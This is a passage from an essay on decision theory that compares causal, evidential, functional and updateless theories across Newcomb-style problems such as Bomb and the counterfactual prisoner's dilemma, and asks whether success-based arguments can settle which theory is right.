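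Updateless CDT takes one box in this table only because the graph has an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction. If the predictor instead read the agent's DNA at birth, the graph has no such arrow, and updateless CDT recommends taking both boxes, like the causal planner in the earlier discussion of that case. So even with the rule as the chosen node, the recommendation depends on what comes before the rule in the graph.

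The theories also need different evidence. A follower of EDT can watch similar agents face the problem and record what they do and what they get. A follower of CDT needs an experiment that assigns acts to them at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign decision rules instead of acts. For FDT, nobody has yet described an experiment that could, even in principle, show what happens under a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

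### When a prediction problem is well defined

Showing an agent the result of a prediction can let her falsify it. Suppose a predictor puts a million in the transparent box if and only if he expects the agent to take one box. She decides to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there. She does the opposite of whatever he predicts, so he cannot be reliable. Meacham avoided this difficulty by ruling out such policies.

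MacDermott and colleagues change the problem so that the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Under her contrary policy, she would take both boxes in that case, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This does not falsify the forecast, which was about what she would do if the box were full.

Their general principle is that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on the decision itself. If the prediction depended on the decision, and the decision depended on seeing the prediction, the arrows in the graph would form a loop, which this kind of graph doesn't allow. Making the prediction depend on the rule avoids this, because the arrows then run from the rule to the prediction and then to the decision. Theories that aren't causal face the difficulty too, since the statistical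 claim that the prediction matches the act 99% of the time is false of an agent who always does the opposite of what was predicted.

A problem can therefore be well defined even if people disagree about who is choosing. The transparent-box problem is well defined once the predictor forecasts the agent's rule, but CDT and FDT still recommend different choices.

### Choosing the frame and the node

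The definition of a Cartesian frame doesn't determine which part of the world is the agent. Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets may or may not melt. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does, and neutral otherwise. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is not cool, by trapping sunlight, in the same sense that Alice can ensure that the button goes down. Shah says that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, and he recommends using a frame only for a part of the world that one already regards as capable of making choices.

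One can also swap the rows and columns of any frame. In Newcomb's problem, this makes the opaque box the agent and puts the person in its environment. Garrabrant presents each frame as one way of dividing up the world, and says in a footnote that he doubts that the world has a single "true" set of variables. If he is right, there may be no single correct frame.

The graphs also leave open what the agent is choosing. A follower of CDT can draw a graph that includes her decision rule and still insist that she is choosing only her act. MacDermott and colleagues say their classification is simpler than Garrabrant's, but they don't claim it is more fundamental. They consider the rule because agents who act as they would have committed themselves to act usually find the million in the transparent box. A causal decision theorist can accept every arrow in their graph and still deny that this is a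 reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

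## Whether results can show which division is right

The causal decision theorist insists that she is choosing only her act. Defenders of FDT respond by comparing how much money each theory's followers make. If a theory's way of dividing the agent makes its followers richer, that seems to be a reason to accept the division.

In a passage quoted in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want out of life. They add that it would be strange if some other theory were correct and parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children. *On Functional Decision Theory* sums up the idea as judging whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, but applying this measure requires already knowing who the agent is.

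### Experiments on acts and on theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, develops the argument more carefully. Followers of EDT get rich in Newcomb's original problem but not in the version with transparent boxes. Followers of a success-first theory do well in both. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist running a drug trial, who varies the treatment, controls for everything else and counts the recoveries. In the decision theorist's imagined trials, people's beliefs match the real chances, they have unlimited time to calculate, and nobody rewards or punishes them for holding a particular theory. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning the treated patients would not count against a flu drug.

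Newcomb's predictor meets this last condition, because he pays for a forecast of one-boxing whatever theory leads to it. Greene therefore rejects the common reply that he is rewarding irrationality. But the result of the trial depends on what it varies:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
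| The act | Only what is statistically unrelated to the act | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works |
| The theory people follow | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

Greene thinks that a trial of rational choice should vary the theory. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, but it would be odd if being rational did too. So among people who are alike in these other respects, those who do best should be the most rational. Ahmed's variation on the story of Death and the two cities makes this appealing. For $1, the traveller can let a coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict the coin. Half of those who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies. A theory that does well should recommend paying, but Greene finds it less clear that a trial of acts would favour paying.

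Choosing what to vary in a trial divides the agent. If the trial varies acts, the agent is the person standing in front of the boxes, but if it varies theories, the agent is someone who existed before the forecast. Greene says that earlier agent begins when it can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, a trial that started earlier would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. So the trials show how well people do under a division that someone has already chosen. A causal decision theorist can also deny that rationality leaves her worse off, because by her measure it earns her an extra $1,000.

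### Richer from whose standpoint

*You're Not One "You"* objects that the argument from riches is circular, because it defends favouring one of several selves by pointing out how well that self does. In the coin-toss game, the people who would pay on tails are richer only from the standpoint before the toss, and the two sides disagree about whether to choose from that standpoint.

The essay therefore treats the choice of standpoint as a free parameter. If a player maximises expected value for her possible future selves, given what she now knows, she gets EDT's advice. If she maximises it for everyone who runs her decision procedure, given what was known before the toss, she gets FDT's. Both sides can agree on all the calculations. The essay, whose author prefers EDT, admits that a follower of EDT who cited the dollar she kept as support for her theory would also be arguing in a circle. It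 directs the objection at FDT because FDT's defenders more often appeal to performance.

Caspar Oesterheld had already argued that CDT and EDT have no agreed measure of performance, even for a single problem. In Newcomb's problem, a supporter of EDT can compare the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, while a supporter of CDT can compare what each person won with what they would have won by choosing differently. Each measure favours the theory it came from. Oesterheld suspects that agreeing on a measure would be about as hard as agreeing on a theory, because it is fairly easy to derive either one from the other. Greene's trials support this suspicion, since the first two rows of the table reproduce CDT and EDT.

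Jesse Clifton and a co-author likewise argue that "winning" offers very little guidance in choosing between CDT, EDT and theories like FDT. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a fact about which decision theory is better, comparing the dispute to one about the best programming language. The lack of a neutral measure means that results can't settle the question by themselves, but it doesn't establish anti-realism, because there may be other reasons to prefer a theory.

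### Tournaments

One of Kollin's readers suggested settling the matter by experiment. Programs that follow different theories could be run in a simulated world full of predictors, police officers with pairs of prisoners, and drivers in deserts, and the program that ended up richest would win. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a similar competition, in which programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

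Unless one theory does at least as well as the others in every problem, which theory does best overall depends on how often each problem comes up. Kollin points out that a follower of FDT would do badly in a world full of problems like Schwarz's story of the man deciding whether to have children, and well in a world full of coin-toss games. Another reader noted that a program could beat all the others by recognising each problem and switching to whichever theory wins it. But the program would need advance information about the problems it will face, which real agents seldom have.

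A tournament would also need a scoring rule. Suppose the programs play the coin-toss game 1,000 times and the coin lands tails 500 times. A program that pays finishes $500 ahead, and one that refuses breaks even. If only the tails rounds count, the program that pays finishes $500 behind. Adding up all the rounds is the natural way to score a program that plays all of them, but it already treats the program that saw heads and the one that saw tails as one player.

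### Newcomb's Revenge and fair problems

Schwarz doubts that one-boxers would do better across all decision problems. His Newcomb's Revenge also has a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one. A demon has worked out what you would do in Newcomb's problem, and she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there and nothing if you would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in this game, so people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000 and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is rarer than Newcomb's predictor.

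One reader replied that vengeful demons are rare, whereas real people often offer trust to those they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem. Schwarz answered that real people also care about others and about their own integrity and reputation. If so, honouring that trust may be best for them under CDT too, and their success doesn't favour FDT.

The online essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT by limiting which problems count. The agent must know how the game works, including what simulations of her might exist, and the predictor may respond only to what she does, not to her theory. In Newcomb's Revenge, a simulated follower of FDT who knew that her answer might be for the demon would say "both boxes", and the real follower would collect $1,001,000. The real follower loses only if the demon makes the simulation believe it is playing the ordinary game.

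If predictors can deceive people in this way, any theory can be made to win. Suppose the agent believes that option A pays $10 and option B nothing, when the opposite is true. A theory that always did the reverse of what CDT recommends would then beat CDT, EDT and FDT. The essay also invents Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem, and scores the theories on all three games:

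| | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge, with deception | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology, with deception | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Give each game a weight for how much it should count: n for Newcomb's problem, r for the Revenge and a for the Apology. FDT's lead is then:

n × $999,000 + (a − r) × $1,000,000

The essay gives the Revenge and the Apology equal weight because they mirror each other, so they cancel out and FDT wins. If the Revenge counted as much as Newcomb's problem and the Apology didn't count at all, CDT would win by n × $1,000. Equal weighting is reasonable when we know nothing about which demons exist, but it is still an assumption about the world.

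A comment on the essay shows that what FDT recommends can depend on these weights too. Suppose the agent may be in a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 and $1,000 at stake, or she may be a simulation whose answer to that problem decides a Revenge worth a billion. If she cares equally about both games, then under FDT she should take both boxes even in the small one. So FDT may have no fixed answer to Newcomb's problem unless we specify which other problems it might be connected to.

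The rules also make CDT's score of $1,000 in the table doubtful. That is the score of someone who is certain she is not a simulation, and the rules don't justify that certainty. If a simulation can't tell that it is one, Aaronson's argument gives a follower of CDT a reason to take one box. One reader similarly concluded that CDT and FDT recommend the same act under these rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". This test excludes the Revenge, where the money depends on what she would do in another game. Greene's condition doesn't exclude it, because the demon responds to a forecast of an act and not to a theory.

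But we have to decide where a dilemma ends before we can apply the test. In the coin-toss game, the player who sees heads gets $2 because of what she would have done on tails. If a single agent plays the whole game, what she would have done on tails is part of her behaviour in the same dilemma, so the game is fair. If the player who sees heads and the player who sees tails are separate choosers, each facing her own dilemma, the game is as unfair as Newcomb's Revenge. So we can't use the test to decide between these divisions of the player.

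### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb tests the argument from riches with a case in which FDT recommends taking a box that visibly holds a bomb, which would kill the agent. The long-dead predictor left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right-hand box and so put a bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so her choice can't earn her a reputation. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Here that means paying $100 for the right-hand box.

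MacAskill goes too far in saying that FDT does very badly here on any precise version of "utility achieved", since one such version compares dispositions before the prediction is made. At that point, someone disposed to take the left-hand box whatever she sees has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, while someone disposed to take the right-hand box is certain to lose $100. By that measure, the left is better unless she puts the loss from burning at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars.

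Abram Demski defended the left-hand box in a comment. He thinks that a decision problem should always come with a clear way of getting agents into it, which he calls its construction, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across the whole construction. The statement of Bomb implies that the agent could have seen an empty box instead, so those cases count too. Another defender compared the woman facing the bomb to a gambler who complains that a trillion-trillion-to-one bet was bad because he lost it.

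The comparison with a gambler is a little unfair, since a gambler who has lost has nothing left to choose, whereas the agent can still walk away for $100. Guaranteed Payoffs isn't neutral either, because it requires her to start from what she knows when she chooses, and someone who evaluates whole policies denies that she should. Still, the case shows how much FDT's defenders must accept, and many people who are happy to leave $1,000 in a transparent box won't accept it.

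One reader noticed that the description leaves out what the simulation saw. The case is a problem for FDT only if the simulation saw a bomb too. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box, and the predictor would have put no bomb there. A woman who sees a bomb would then know that the predictor had made a mistake. FDT could recommend the right-hand box to her, because the forecast depended only on the output for an empty box, and the output for a bomb is separate.

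MacAskill also objects to judging choices by what the agent believed beforehand. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have now tasted both and prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that even by your earlier beliefs, the best policy is to choose whichever you turn out to prefer. This answers the sandwich case, but in Bomb the policy that looked best beforehand conflicts with the act that looks best now.

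### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In the cases so far, the person who pays or burns does so for the sake of situations she isn't in. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_it independently proposed, seems different. In their version, the predictor asks her for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way.

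| Policy | You see heads | You see tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

People who always pay are $9,900 better off than people who never pay, whether we compare them before the toss, after heads or after tails. So the objection that paying looks good only before the toss doesn't apply here. Leong concludes that we shouldn't choose by considering only the possibilities consistent with what we know, because someone who did so would refuse to pay whichever way the coin landed.

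A critic replied that you don't have to care about a counterfactual self to pay in this game. If your two choices are strongly linked, paying is correlated with receiving $10,000 in the real world. You can therefore pay in this game and refuse to pay in the original coin-toss game. Leong accepted that the two answers are compatible.

The table also shows that always paying is not the best policy for everyone. A player who sees tails does best if her policy is to pay only on heads, because she then collects $10,000 and pays nothing. Always paying is the obvious choice only if her two responses must match. A follower of CDT denies that they must, so she still refuses to pay. The game removes the dispute over the ex ante standpoint, but she and her critics still disagree about the link between the two choices, as they do in the original Newcomb's problem.

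### What the agent controls and cares about

If results can't show which division is right, perhaps the agent should be defined by what she controls. She would then include whatever her decision settles, and everything else would be her surroundings. This rules out genetic decision theory. One of Kollin's readers added that people learn the limits of their control by testing them. A mafia boss, unlike an ordinary member, can reasonably think of himself as deciding for the group. But such tests reveal only the causal control that everyone already accepts. They can't show whether a prisoner controls a perfect twin's choice, because the twins' choices would match either way.

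The same reader would tell a prisoner to ask himself whom he cares about, and to cooperate if that includes his family. This advice works when the other person exists and the prisoner's choice can benefit them. It doesn't explain why someone should leave $1,000 in a transparent box, since her later self can share all her earlier self's concerns and still have reason to take the money.

The usual reason for maximising expected utility is that a person's many decisions should fit together. A comment on *You're Not One "You"* argues that this reason does not apply to an agent who makes only one decision, about its whole policy. Such an agent needs another reason to care about the average across possible outcomes. The argument from riches depends on that average, because it counts an average of $0.50 per toss as a gain even for people who lose a dollar.

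### What a decision theory is for

MacAskill thinks that CDT and FDT may not be competing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Likewise, CDT and EDT are criteria for which acts are right, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which procedure would be best for an agent to run. The best procedure depends on the world. If FDT's followers were burned at the stake, a parent should hope that her daughter followed a different theory. The best procedure also depends on what the parent knows. If she knew what was in the opaque box and her daughter didn't, MacAskill says, she should hope that her daughter followed CDT.

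MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge acts and people separately. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, while the right kind of person to be is someone who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what she is like. Parfit drew a similar distinction and called the result rational irrationality. MacAskill doesn't use that term because, in his view, the act of cooperating is irrational and only the disposition that leads to it is rational.

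The forum essay that introduced the "great commitment" similarly proposes that FDT is really a theory of commitment. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover what we should bind our future selves to do, even when doing it would be irrational. The earlier *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, describes updateless decision theory in similar terms, as a matter of what you would have committed to before you had observed anything. Someone who has made the commitment takes the box with the bomb out of loyalty to her past self, and nobody has to call her choice rational.

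The argument from riches is much stronger on this reading. Someone deciding whether to bind herself hasn't yet seen a coin or a box, so she actually occupies the ex ante standpoint. The essay says that making the great commitment is good by definition. That may be true of a commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, but it doesn't tell her which commitments those are. If demons like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are common enough, she would do better to commit to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. She would still need CDT, EDT or some other theory to work out what her commitments would bring about when she deals with someone who merely resembles her. The essay concludes that the reading ultimately fails, because its author doesn't think anyone can avoid metaphysical questions about the choice.

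Demski resists the idea that the theories simply answer different questions. He describes an advice stance, in which a decision problem consists of a person's beliefs and values at one moment and the acts available to her. In what he calls the design stance, a problem takes a whole decision procedure as input, may run it several times in real or imagined situations, and returns a result. We can then calculate how well the procedure does on average.

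The design stance can also show that a procedure doesn't fit a problem. Suppose everyone follows CDT in the smoking lesion problem. They all smoke, so the statistics linking smoking to the lesion can't be true of them. Demski says a theory doesn't deserve criticism for how it performs in a problem that its followers couldn't face with accurate beliefs. So he requires problems to be calibrated, meaning that what the agent expects matches what happens.

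Demski gives two versions of this requirement, and they favour different theories. One allows a predictor to imagine an agent who sees a full box when there is no such box. If we accept this version and judge procedures by their average results, updateless decision theory does best, and its followers leave the $1,000 and pay on tails. The stricter version requires even imagined agents to have accurate beliefs, so they must know that they might be imaginary. An agent who updates on what she sees can then often reach the same choices, as in the simulation argument. Demski leans towards the first version because it seems more general, but he sees some merit in both. He also considers it a drawback that updateless decision theory needs somebody to supply the agent's starting beliefs, which CDT and EDT do not.

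Averaging results makes sense for a designer, who has to choose a procedure before knowing what its user will see. Someone already in front of the boxes could object that she wants advice rather than a design. Demski answers that an agent's decisions normally share a purpose, as the parts of an animal do, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. But he doesn't think the shared purpose always requires paying when the coin lands tails. An agent may want money only in the world that turns out to be real. She then learns from the coin which world she cares about, and she can refuse to pay without working against herself. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this last idea.
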